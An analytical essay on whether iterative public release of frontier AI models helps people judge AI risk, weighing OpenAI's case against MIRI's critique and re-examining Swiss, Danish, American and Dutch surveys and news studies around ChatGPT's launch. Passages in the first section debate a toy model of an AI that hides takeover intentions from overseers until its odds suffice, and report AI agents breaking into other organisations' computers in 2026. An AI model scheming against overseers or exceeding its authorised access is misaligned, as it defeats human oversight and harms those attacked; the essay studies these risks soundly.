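# Do public releases of frontier AI models help people judge AI risk accurately?

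## The case for learning from releases, and how it can be tested

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and each decides who may use its own. In a public release, anyone who signs up or downloads the model can use it. In a limited release, the developer gives the model only to outside organisations it chooses. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model, including for research, whether or not outsiders have access.

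OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has for years defended public release as a way to make AI safer. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases successively stronger models so that the company and the rest of society can learn from each one. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the company released early versions "so that people can form intuitions". He added that the strategy was controversial at first but had since become the industry standard.

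Researchers can test part of this argument. If people form better intuitions by living with AI as it improves, their beliefs about it should become more accurate as models are released.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI made the best-known version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), a few months after it launched ChatGPT. The company uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, "personally experience the benefits and downsides of these systems", and put regulation in place while the stakes are still fairly low. The company also hoped to face fewer situations where the world has only one chance to get something right.

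Two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI tied the policy to a change in its view of how AI develops. It had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, so it made sense to practice by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its text generator GPT-2. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to study the current one in use, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

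Written out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Progress in AI is gradual, so each new model is a modest step beyond the one before.
2. People who use a model learn what it can do and how it fails.
3. What they learn about today's models tells them something about tomorrow's.
4. People and governments that understand AI better make better decisions about it.
5. Therefore, releasing models one after another leaves society better prepared than holding them back and releasing a much stronger one later.

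Gradual progress has defenders outside the AI companies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI changes the world when people turn new methods into applications and industries take those up, and that each of these stages can move only so fast. OpenAI borrowed the phrase "normal technology" in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) to describe AI of about that year's capability, which it said society can adapt to with ordinary policy tools. That judgement tells us little about much stronger AI.

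In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) accepted the value of gradualism but denied that OpenAI was practising it. He argued that a company that wanted society to adjust would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, had helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February, and was already preparing GPT-4. He granted only that OpenAI was not doing years of research in secret and releasing it all at once. His complaint seems right on this point, because capability can improve smoothly and still improve faster than people can adjust to it.

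The claim that people learn from using AI models is ambiguous about which people learn. A developer can read records of a vast number of sessions, while a user sees only her own. When OpenAI gives examples of learning from deployment, the learner is often OpenAI. In an account of models that work unsupervised for long periods, OpenAI described how failures led it to pause access, build new tests and add monitoring before it restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model may do. Altman went further at a conference in November 2026, after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' computers. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, he called the incidents lessons and said that contact with reality is the only way the company knows to make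 the technology safe. These accounts are decent evidence that developers learn from use, but hardly any evidence that the public does. A developer could also learn a good deal from a limited release.

Alexander reconstructed one way that releases might lead to better decisions. In this account, an AI will at some point do something frightening, everyone will agree that the danger is real, and governments and companies will respond. It would be better for this to happen five years before the really dangerous systems arrive than five months before. Alexander doubted the plan because it depends on governments responding sensibly to the crisis and on companies using their lead to work on safety instead of lucrative products.

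OpenAI has never presented the policy as unconditional. In 2023 it wrote that the balance of benefits and harms could shift if releases empowered malicious actors, disrupted society or sped up an unsafe race, and that it would then change its plans significantly. In 2025 it listed alternatives to a full release: deploying a model in constrained settings, limiting it to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats that society has to contend with and understand each level of capability, but adds that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy.

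### Do today's models inform about tomorrow's?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, disputes drawing conclusions about future models from present ones. In an early list of reasons for its pessimism, MIRI described making advanced AI safe as a problem that people must solve "on the first critical try", without the unlimited retries that scientists usually get. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, built their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* around the same point. They divide history into a Before, when no AI is able to overpower humanity, and an After, when one is. They argue that safety methods have to work in After, even though people can learn only from what happens in Before.

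*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025), written by a MIRI author in a personal capacity, argues that "continuous" progress means progress in line with past trends, and that a trend can be both predictable and extremely fast. OpenAI itself expected a transformation, starting within a few years, that would leave the world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s. Foreseeing such a change does not make it manageable. In answer to OpenAI's appeal to uncertainty, the reply argues that not knowing whether a system would kill everyone is a reason to wait before building it. It also notes that OpenAI said in 2023 that its methods of the time, which depended on humans supervising the AI, would not scale to systems much smarter than people.

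OpenAI had already conceded some of this in its 2025 statement, which described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher giving his own view, answered more fully in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He denied that there will be a clean line between Before and After, since different skills pass the human level at different times. In hacking, for instance, he expects AI to match a top expert, later a top team, and later still a leading state, with noticeable gaps in between. He argued that if models were developing a tendency to pursue hidden goals, they would be caught while the harm was still modest, and the failures would grow over the years. A disaster would then mean that humanity had "many shots and missed them all", rather than missing its only one.

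A defender of the book replied beneath Barak's essay that however gradually AI crosses the gap, someone still has to generalise from a situation where people can observe a failure and learn from it to one where "failure kills the observer". Another commenter used a toy model to show how steady growth can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI's chance of succeeding at a takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act only when the chance reaches 23%. For 22 days its overseers see a well-behaved system and find no sign of a problem in their data.

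Barak thought this story required too much perfection. There will be many copies of many models from several companies, and some would presumably act too early and be detected. One analogy in the discussion was testing a colleague as the pretend dictator of a town and then making him the real dictator of a country. Barak answered that there would actually be a long line of such colleagues, rising from intern to manager to mayor, and that every one of them would have to hide his intentions flawlessly while still making mistakes at everything else. He accepted that scheming is among the harder things to study.

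I doubt that evidence from today's models can settle this dispute, since each side can explain a run of well-behaved systems. But the dispute matters more for some risks than others. Fraud, bad medical advice and job losses grow gradually, so a person who has seen a small version can reasonably imagine a larger one. For a takeover by a system smarter than its overseers, MIRI's argument implies that someone could know everything about today's models and still worry far too little. Barak's position depends on people interpreting the early failures correctly, and he acknowledged that we might "explain away" the warnings and end up in a very bad place anyway.

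### Knowledge, risk estimates and concern

A release may change what people know about a model's capabilities, how probable they think various harms are, and how worried they feel. One of these can easily change without a matching change in the others. For example, someone who watches a chatbot invent a court case learns something true about its reliability, but she may also conclude that AI is too stupid ever to be dangerous. She may then worry less about the future of humanity and more about lawyers relying on chatbots.

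Knowledge of capabilities is the easiest to check. On any given date, the best public model either can or can't pass a certain exam or write a working program from a plain description. Researchers can ask people how likely they think such statements are to be true, then compare the answers with the facts. People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 70% of the statements they give a 70% chance turn out to be true. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. An answer of 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false.

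Even what people learn from using a model can become outdated. Someone who tried ChatGPT in early 2023 would have correctly concluded that it botched long sums, but this is no longer true of later models. Barak also points out that an AI typically does worse on other tasks than a human with the same exam score. So a user who extrapolates from one impressive or silly answer, as one reasonably would with a person, can badly overestimate or underestimate the model.

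Estimates of risk are much harder to score, because the events in question mostly haven't happened, and nobody would be left to score them after human extinction. Suppose one person gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years and another gives 50%. If ten years pass without one, the first person will have assigned a probability of 0.95 to what happened and the second 0.5, so a decade of evidence will favour the first by a factor of only 1.9.

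Researchers therefore use stand-ins for the truth. One is expert opinion, but experts disagree widely about the largest risks. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% without aggressive policy action, while OpenAI remarked in 2023 that some people in the field consider the risks of AGI "fictitious". People whose views move towards those of experts could therefore end up almost anywhere in that range, and if the experts share a mistake, people will adopt it too. The other stand-in is later events. For example, if people predict that AI-assisted break-ins will become common, the next few years will show whether they were right. This works well for frequent, near-term harms, but for rare or distant ones the evidence arrives too late or not at all.

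A rise in concern after a release doesn't show whether people have learned anything, because concern by itself can't be accurate or inaccurate. Two people who both believe there is a 5% chance of disaster may worry to different degrees because one has small children or a nervous temperament, and neither is making an error. Concern still matters politically, and a rise in it may be a sign that people's estimates of the risk have changed.

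### What surveys around a launch can show

In the simplest design, pollsters ask people the same question before and after a launch and measure how much the answers changed. Estimating the launch's effect from that change requires several more assumptions.

A panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, can detect changes of opinion that a repeated cross-section, which asks a new sample the same question each time, would miss. Suppose that 40% of people are worried in October, before a launch, and 40% in January, after it. Nobody may have changed their mind, or 15% of the population may have become worried while another 15% stopped, which would mean that the launch had a large effect but pushed different people in opposite directions. However, some panel members drop out between rounds, often not at random, and those who stay may start to follow AI news because pollsters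 keep asking them about it.

Survey results can also change by chance. If two rounds each use a new random sample of 1,000 people, a share near 50% can differ by about four percentage points between them even if opinion has not changed. Many samples are not random, and a change in the kind of people who answer can look like a change of opinion. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues, drew on a database of 189 public opinion studies. Of the 112 whose sampling could be compared, 43% had recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments to make them resemble the population, and only 18% had used probability samples, in which everyone has a known chance of selection.

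Survey answers also shift with the phrasing and order of questions, and a summary can mislead even when the question was good. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a British survey in which 43% of adults considered AI's risks and benefits equal, 28% thought the risks were greater, and 14% thought the benefits were greater. Reporting only that pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one would leave out the largest group. Keeping the wording fixed between survey rounds helps, but a launch can change what the words mean to respondents. Researchers have found that some people connect AI with robots, and Dreksler and colleagues suspect that this will shift as people get used to tools like ChatGPT. If it does, a person asked about "AI" before and after trying a chatbot may be thinking of robots the first time and chatbots the second.

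The subject of a survey question also matters. In the database, 88% of questions concerned what people think, a category that mixes factual knowledge with judgements of good and bad. Only 4% concerned what they feel. To measure knowledge, pollsters often ask people to rate their own familiarity with AI, and less often test them with questions that have right answers. After a big launch, more people will say they know about AI, but this doesn't show whether their beliefs about it are correct.

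The biggest difficulty is separating the effect of a launch from the effects of other events around it. ChatGPT, the Bing chatbot and GPT-4 all came out within about four months, amid many news stories and public warnings. Comparing a survey from autumn 2022 with one from spring 2023 measures the combined effect of everything in between. Researchers could compare people who used the new model with people who didn't, but people choose whether to use it, and the two groups probably differed from the start in age, job and enthusiasm. A panel helps a little, since researchers can check what users believed before they signed up. Frequent surveys also help, because a jump in the week of a launch is stronger evidence of its effect than a drift over six months, but they are scarce. At the start of 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running tracker of attitudes to AI in the United States.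 A German tracker surveyed a thousand people a month between 2020 and 2024.

### Learning from experience, and rare events

Even if people do learn from using a model, there is reason to expect them to give rare events too little weight. Psychologists have found that people tend to do this when they learn odds from experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev offered people a choice between a certain prize of 3 and a gamble with an 80% chance of a prize of 4 and a 20% chance of nothing. Among participants who read a description of the odds, 36% took the gamble. Others had to discover the odds by pressing buttons that each showed one outcome per press, as many times as they liked, before choosing for real. Of these, 88% took the gamble, as if the chance of getting nothing were smaller than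 it was.

This happens partly because people stop sampling early, and a small sample often contains few or no examples of the rare outcome. People also give more weight to what they saw most recently, which is usually the common outcome.

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. If a serious failure occurs once in 1,000 sessions, a person has a 0.999 chance of avoiding it in any one session, and a chance of 0.999 to the power 200, or about 0.82, of avoiding it in 200 sessions. So 82% of people with that much experience have never seen the failure. Another 16% have seen it once, which is a rate of once in 200 sessions, five times the true rate. The remaining 2% have seen it more often. The average of the rates people observe equals the true rate, but no individual observes that rate. A person needs 693 sessions for an even chance of seeing the failure at least once, and nearly 3,000 for a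 95% chance.

Across a million people with 200 sessions each, however, the failure will occur about 200,000 times. A developer that looks through its records can hardly miss it, and a journalist who asks around will soon find victims. So a public release brings rare failures to light, but most people will hear of them from someone else. People who read about a rare event, rather than experiencing it themselves, tend to give it too much weight, so the same release could make newspaper readers too alarmed about a failure that the model's users worry about too little.

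The 82% figure assumes that the failure is equally likely in every session and that people recognise it when it happens. A user who believes a model's confident false answer has encountered a failure without recognising it. Failures also cluster in certain kinds of use. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and help with letters could have 10,000 sessions without learning how the same model behaves when it works unsupervised overnight on a company's servers.

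## ChatGPT, November 2022: surveys from before and after the launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, free to anyone with an account. Companies had built AI into news feeds, voice assistants and loan decisions for years, mostly out of sight. ChatGPT let ordinary people type in their own questions and judge the answers, so it is the release most likely to have taught the public about AI.

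People quickly heard of ChatGPT, but many never tried it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,488 Swiss adults in the summer of 2023. It found that 96% had heard of ChatGPT, 45% had tried it and 15% used it regularly. The figures for use are probably too high for Switzerland as a whole, because nearly half of the respondents had a university degree and the researchers didn't adjust these figures for education. *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a group of Danes in 2024 whose average age was 65. Only 20% had used ChatGPT, and about as many had never heard of it.

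Both teams had asked the same questions before the launch, which few researchers had done. Two American studies had too. *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024), a Stony Brook University press release, describes Jason Jones and Steven Skiena's surveys of the general public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials of counties, towns and townships. Only the Danish study surveyed the same people both times.

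| Study | Who answered | Before the launch | After the launch | Same people? | Had used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Swiss adults | January–February 2022 (1,514) | July–August 2023 (1,488) | No | 45% |
| Stony Brook University | US adults | March 2021 (nearly 500) | April 2023 (nearly 500) | No | Not reported |
| Hatz and colleagues | Local elected officials in the US | Spring 2022 (524) | May–June 2023 (504) | No | Not reported |
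| Isaksen and colleagues | Adults in central Denmark, about half with diabetes | Spring 2022 (5,899) | 2024 (5,899) | Yes | 20% |

### Acceptance of AI

The Swiss survey covered seven decisions that computers already make or soon could: spotting fake news, pricing insurance, granting loans, diagnosing patients, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a patient's therapy and releasing prisoners. For each, people rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it would be for an AI system to decide. They then chose how to divide the work between human and machine.

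Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of people who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% before the launch to 30% after it, while the share who found it "definitely acceptable" fell from 13% to 10%. Support for leaving the decision to humans alone, without advice from an AI, rose from 18% to 26%. Support for some mixture of human and AI fell from 72% of answers to two thirds in 2023. Average acceptance fell by a statistically significant amount for at least four of the seven decisions.

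Baumann and colleagues also conclude that existing gaps widened between women and men, between graduates and others, and between French and German speakers, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that acceptance fell. For example, women's average rating of AI diagnosis was 0.37 points below men's in 2022 and 0.51 points below in 2023. The standard error of that 0.14-point increase is about 0.15, so chance could easily explain it. Some of the other changes look large. The share who wanted only humans to decide about ending a therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers, and from 28% to 32% among German speakers.

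The Swiss answers are hard to interpret as lessons from ChatGPT. ChatGPT doesn't set insurance prices or decide which prisoners to release. Programs that do are trained on insurance claims or criminal records, so a chatbot's invented facts are little evidence of how often those programs are wrong. Someone who saw ChatGPT make mistakes may have sensibly concluded that computers are less reliable than she had thought, or she may have learned nothing about reliability and decided that a human should be accountable for decisions about her health. Her answer to a question about acceptance wouldn't show which. The researchers also told respondents to leave aside "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", so the answers have no bearing on the risks that most worry MIRI.

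Attitudes to AI-written text seem to have changed less. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* (Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2024) reports surveys of 1,028 people in Germany in March 2022 and a separate sample of 1,013 in mid-2023. The questions included whether people found such texts useful or intimidating and whether they intended to read them. Most answers were much the same in both years. If first-hand experience of ChatGPT had caused the Swiss change, one would expect the Germans to have changed their minds above all about AI-written text, since that is what ChatGPT produces. The countries and the questions differ, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

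In Denmark, the share of survey respondents who thought the benefits of using AI in healthcare outweighed the risks fell from 40% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. The share who thought the risks were greater doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. The largest group in 2024, at 39%, didn't know.

Isaksen and colleagues could match each person's 2022 and 2024 answers, which showed far more change than the totals did. Of the 2,384 people who saw mainly benefits in 2022, 999 no longer did in 2024. Another 659 saw mainly benefits in 2024 but not in 2022, so the net loss was only 340. Some of this change is surely noise, since people who have never thought much about AI in hospitals may answer differently from one day to the next. The 2024 questionnaire also offered two versions of "don't know" instead of one, which may have drawn in a few people who would otherwise have picked a side.

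### Regulation and expected harm

The share of American officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. The increase is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to random sampling error. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%.

Hatz and colleagues asked officials about 15 specific policies, including bias audits for hiring software, stricter data privacy rules and a tax on companies that use robots. They found no significant change in support for any of them. This may be partly because of the survey's design. Every official answered the general question about regulation, but each answered only five of the 15 policy questions, chosen at random. That left about 170 answers per policy in each year, too few to detect a modest change. It is also easier to agree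 that AI should be regulated than to agree on a specific policy such as a tax.

The officials also seem to have become more pessimistic about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050. Hatz and colleagues describe these expectations as stable, saying that none of the 17 possible effects they asked about changed significantly. But their full results show that officials in 2023 were more pessimistic about six of the 17: jobs, incomes, quality of life, the economy, American democracy and misinformation. Each estimate is close to 0.3 points on a five-point scale for Democrats, with broadly similar figures for Republicans, and each has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. If nothing had changed, one would expect about one such result in 17 tests, and it would be as likely to point towards optimism as towards pessimism.

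The six results lose their significance only after a correction for the large number of tests, which reduces false positives but also misses some real changes. The main analysis counts people who answered "I don't know" as neutral. When the researchers instead estimated what these people would have said, the combined scores for effects on the country as a whole became significantly more pessimistic in 2023.

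Answers to a broader question shifted much more clearly, toward pessimism. In 2022, 37% of officials expected AI's overall effect on the United States up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. It's unclear from the answers which effects officials had in mind, and these could have been anything from unemployment to war.

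### Belief in human-level AI

Jones and Skiena asked Americans three questions about AGI, which they described as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. Between 2021 and 2023, people came to believe more strongly that such a system is possible and became more opposed to giving it the same rights as a human being. Respondents weakly favoured building it both times, with no significant change. Stony Brook University gives no figures for the size of these shifts.

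Whether AGI is possible is the only factual question in the four studies on which ChatGPT was directly relevant evidence. AI progress since 2023 suggests that respondents moved in the right direction. This is a modest success, because people who believe a machine could one day match humans at everything can still hold almost any view about when that will happen or how dangerous it would be.

Some of the shift may also come from a change in who answered. Google closed the survey service that had supplied the 2021 sample, so Jones and Skiena recruited the 2023 sample through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Its members may well know more about chatbots than the average American. The researchers regarded both samples as representative, but a sample that matches the population in age and sex can still contain more people who are interested in computers.

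### What changed, and how much of it was ChatGPT

In these studies, people were warier of AI in 2023 and 2024 than before the launch, and American officials were much readier to regulate it. Acceptance of AI fell modestly in Switzerland and Denmark, where most people still saw some place for it. None of the four studies included a direct question about how worried people felt. The closest evidence comes from the Sentience Institute's American surveys, which *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) draws on. People in those surveys felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021. None of the four studies included a question about human extinction either, though other pollsters asked about it in 2023.

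It is uncertain how much ChatGPT contributed to these changes. Each study has only one survey round from before the launch, so it can't show whether opinion was already becoming more negative in 2021. The earliest round after the launch was in April 2023, by which time Microsoft's Bing chatbot, GPT-4 and Google's Bard were also out.

In the Danish figures, the share of people who saw mainly benefits fell by 5.8 percentage points both among those who had used ChatGPT (from 61.5% to 55.7%) and among those who hadn't (from 35.1% to 29.3%). Four fifths of the sample had never used the chatbot, and a quarter of those had never heard of it. Their own experience with ChatGPT can't have made these non-users less favourable to AI in healthcare. Baumann and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that news stories about chatbots' errors lowered acceptance in Switzerland, which would fit the Danish figures.

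OpenAI's argument depends heavily on people forming intuitions by using the models themselves. A release can also change the opinions of non-users through the press and friends, but then the accuracy of what they learn depends on what others choose to tell them.

### Users and non-users

Only the Danish study can compare how users' and non-users' views changed. The Swiss researchers asked about ChatGPT in 2023, but they hadn't surveyed the same people in 2022, so they couldn't tell what those people used to think. The two American studies don't report who had used ChatGPT.

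Isaksen and colleagues expected ChatGPT to have the most effect on people who had been undecided. They got the idea from a panel of patients and relatives at a diabetes clinic, some of whom said the chatbot had impressed them and changed their minds. The survey results were consistent with this. Among people who answered "don't know" in 2022, 29% of those who went on to use ChatGPT saw mainly benefits in 2024, compared with 14% of those who didn't. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, the odds of moving from "don't know" to "benefits", rather than staying undecided, were still 3.2 times as high for users as for non-users (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.4).

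Among people who started out favourable, 71% of ChatGPT users still saw mainly benefits two years later, compared with 52% of non-users. There was no good evidence that using ChatGPT turned pessimists into optimists or optimists into pessimists. Isaksen and colleagues conclude that exposure to ChatGPT lessened the general decline in favourable views, and they suggest giving the public more contact with useful AI tools.

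The equal falls of 5.8 points are consistent with that conclusion because most users were favourable to begin with, so even a low rate of switching away meant losing many supporters. Only 226 of the 1,195 users had been undecided, so although a high proportion of them became favourable, this added just 65 people. The net loss was about 9% of the users who started out favourable and 16% of the non-users who did. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but neither shows that using ChatGPT caused the difference.

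The people who chose to try ChatGPT were younger, more often men and much better educated than those who didn't. Before ChatGPT existed, 62% of them had been favourable to AI in healthcare, compared with 35% of the others. To account for this, the researchers compared people who gave the same answer in 2022 and adjusted for the characteristics they knew about. But two people who both answered "don't know" can differ in ways that a survey doesn't record, such as their interest in technology.

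A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that ChatGPT has no effect on anybody, and that undecided people are either curious or uninterested. Over two years, 40% of the curious and 10% of the uninterested come to see mainly benefits in medical AI, the curious because they read about it. If two thirds of the people who try ChatGPT are curious, compared with one in eight of those who don't, then 30% of users and 14% of non-users will come to see mainly benefits. The Danish survey found almost exactly these percentages.

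Adjusting for age and education would remove some of this difference, since curious people are probably younger and better educated, but it can't remove all of it. In the same analysis, the odds of becoming favourable were eight times as high for undecided people with more than 15 years of education as for those with less than ten. Education seems to be correlated with many other things that affect opinions about AI, and the study measured it in only three broad bands.

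The survey also doesn't show whether people changed their minds before or after they tried ChatGPT, because respondents answered questions about it only in 2024. Someone who read in 2023 that AI could spot tumours, was impressed, and then opened a ChatGPT account would count as a user who became more favourable, even though her change of mind led her to use the chatbot.

It still seems likely that trying ChatGPT had some effect on some people, as the patients at the clinic said it did. Isaksen and colleagues see widespread uncertainty as a form of disengagement, so they regard a move from "don't know" to a definite opinion as progress even when the opinion is negative. That may be right if the aim is public debate, but whether people's views became more accurate depends on what they learned. Most people used ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool, and people learn very little from drafting letters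 with it about whether a program that reads X-rays does more good than harm, so "don't know" may have been the better calibrated answer.

### Tests of knowledge

None of the four studies tested what people knew about AI's capabilities. The Swiss study measured digital skills by asking people how familiar they were with terms like "cache" and "phishing". In the survey of officials, just over half said they didn't feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI.

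Morning Consult (2023), an American polling company, found that 47% of adults said they had heard of AI and knew a little about it, the same share as in 2021. So people's own impression of their knowledge hadn't obviously grown after several months of ChatGPT. But someone who learned a lot in that time may also have realised how much there was to know, and still described their knowledge as "a little".

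The German researchers, Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, gave people a test with right and wrong answers, made up of 15 statements about AI-written text. One statement claimed that humans can still easily recognise computer-generated speech. The researchers added the test only in 2023, so there is no earlier score to compare it with. In both years, they asked how people thought such systems work, for instance how likely it was that the AI reassembles existing words and texts. The answers changed only slightly, and the researchers describe a lack of knowledge about how the systems produce text, what data they draw on and who is responsible for the result.

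A person can judge correctly what a chatbot can do without knowing any of that. None of these teams tested whether ChatGPT improved such judgements, which would have required asking people in early 2022 how likely it was that a computer could write a passable school essay or a short working program, then asking them again a year later about the best model of the day.

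## How news coverage of a launch changes what people believe

Most of the Danes surveyed in 2024 had never used ChatGPT, so they learned about it from other people, presumably often journalists. Editors decide how much to publish, which dangers to write about and whom to quote, so readers may get an inaccurate picture of the model.

### The Amsterdam study

For *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (2025), Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam surveyed a panel of Dutch adults through most of 2023 and compared their answers with what their newspapers had published. They were looking for a moral panic, a period of intense and mostly hostile debate about something that seems a much bigger threat than it is. Theorists of such panics usually blame journalists for first making a new technology seem important and then making it seem dangerous.

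The researchers asked about ChatGPT in four survey rounds, all after the launch. People who had heard of it used seven-point scales to rate how much it would affect society and whether it would make society worse or better.

| Survey round, 2023 | Respondents | Had heard of ChatGPT | Expected effect (1 = none, 7 = large) | Direction (1 = worse, 7 = better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 1,212 | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
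| March–April | 1,083 | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July–August | 910 | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 750 | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

The team also collected 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT from eleven Dutch news titles. A language model labelled every sentence about ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive, and an article's score was the share of positive sentences minus the share of negative ones. On 100 test sentences, the model's labels agreed fairly well with a human coder's. It was harder to measure how big an effect the articles ascribed to ChatGPT, so the team used two rough measures, which were how far the sentences were from neutral in either direction and how many strong words they contained compared with weak ones.

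To link the two halves, the researchers estimated what each person had probably seen. Suppose someone reads a paper five days a week, and it carried 20 articles about ChatGPT in the four weeks before the survey. That paper adds 5 × 20 = 100 to the reader's exposure. If its average sentiment was −0.1, it adds 100 × −0.1 = −10 to the reader's exposure to sentiment. The researchers added up these products over all the outlets each person used.

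People with more exposure heard of ChatGPT sooner. Among those who hadn't yet heard of it, the statistical model predicts that 45% of people with fairly low exposure (one standard deviation below average) would hear of it by the next round, compared with 54% of people with fairly high exposure. Education mattered more, as the gap between people with higher and middling education was about two and a half times as large in log odds.

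The tone of the coverage people read made no detectable difference to their opinions. When a person's exposure to negative coverage was one standard deviation higher, their rating of ChatGPT's effect on society was 0.01 standard deviations lower (standard error 0.04). An effect of more than about 0.12 points on the seven-point scale is therefore unlikely, at least for exposure as the team measured it. Over the year, the share of negative sentences in the coverage fell slightly and the share of neutral ones rose. Dubèl and colleagues conclude that there was no sign of panic in the press or among the public.

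That verdict looks right for the year as a whole, but it leaves out a change in the spring. Between the first two rounds, people came to expect a larger and worse effect from ChatGPT, and both shifts are several times their standard errors. GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development both came out in those weeks. People who had only just heard of ChatGPT are unlikely to explain the shifts, because their ratings would have had to average about 6.4 for size and 2.4 for direction. The average expected effect was higher in October than in January. The researchers report a decline over time because their regression uses the first round only as a baseline and so captures the levelling off that followed. Opinion about whether ChatGPT would do good or harm had recovered by the summer, which would be unusual for a panic.

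This design also compares readers of different newspapers, so if every Dutch paper ran the same frightening story in the same week, it would miss any increase in worry that all their readers shared. The team estimated exposure from reading habits that people had reported once, before the first of these rounds, and such imprecise estimates tend to hide real effects. Still, they did predict who would hear of ChatGPT.

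### The AI anxiety index

The Dutch articles begin in January 2023, so they can't show how coverage changed when ChatGPT launched. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), by Sanguinetti and Palomo of the University of Málaga, compares headlines about AI in ten newspapers in Europe and the United States from the six months before the launch and the six months after. The number of headlines rose from 273 to 1,409.

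They used "AI anxiety" to mean the unease that comes from portraying AI as alien, opaque and independent of the people who make it. They scored each headline on nine features. These included whether AI was the grammatical subject, whether it was described as doing something human, whether the headline was about the future or phrased as a question, how few real people and places it named, and whether it mentioned dangers such as AI replacing people or escaping their control. They then combined the nine scores into one index from 0 to 10.

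The index rose by 11% overall after the launch, but it fell by 7% in the five national papers and rose by 61% in the five regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that papers with little experience of covering AI handled the sudden boom less well. They may be right, but part of the regional rise probably comes from a change in each paper's share of the headlines. Sanguinetti and Palomo's growth figures imply that *La Voz de Galicia*, a Spanish paper with the lowest index of all ten, supplied about three quarters of the regional headlines before the launch and only about a third afterwards, so the regional average would have risen even if no paper had changed its style.

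Negative sentiment in the headlines rose by 59% and positive sentiment fell by 26%, though positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones.

A headline can score high on Sanguinetti and Palomo's index and still be true, although they treat a higher score as a sign of distortion because they regard the alien picture as a misconception. When AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, for example, an accurate headline would have had AI as its subject, used a verb normally used for people, and mentioned a danger. The alien picture may also be less common in full articles than in headlines. Language that gave AI a human-like mind was present but not dominant in 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024, according to a summary of *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*.

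### The month after a release

Comparing half-years mixes the effect of a launch with the effects of everything that followed it. In a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) compared the 30 days before and after a release. He used a program to score how positive the wording was in 14,752 American articles, and found no overall change in the trend after ChatGPT came out. Tone gradually became more positive in left-leaning and centrist outlets and less positive in right-leaning ones.

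The overall result is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. At the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, the change in trend would have made coverage more negative by about 1.3 standard deviations by the end of the month. Paluch also collected only articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence", so he missed those that mentioned ChatGPT without using that phrase. Most of the coverage came later. In the European and American headlines, stories about AI were ten times as common in May 2023 as in November 2022.

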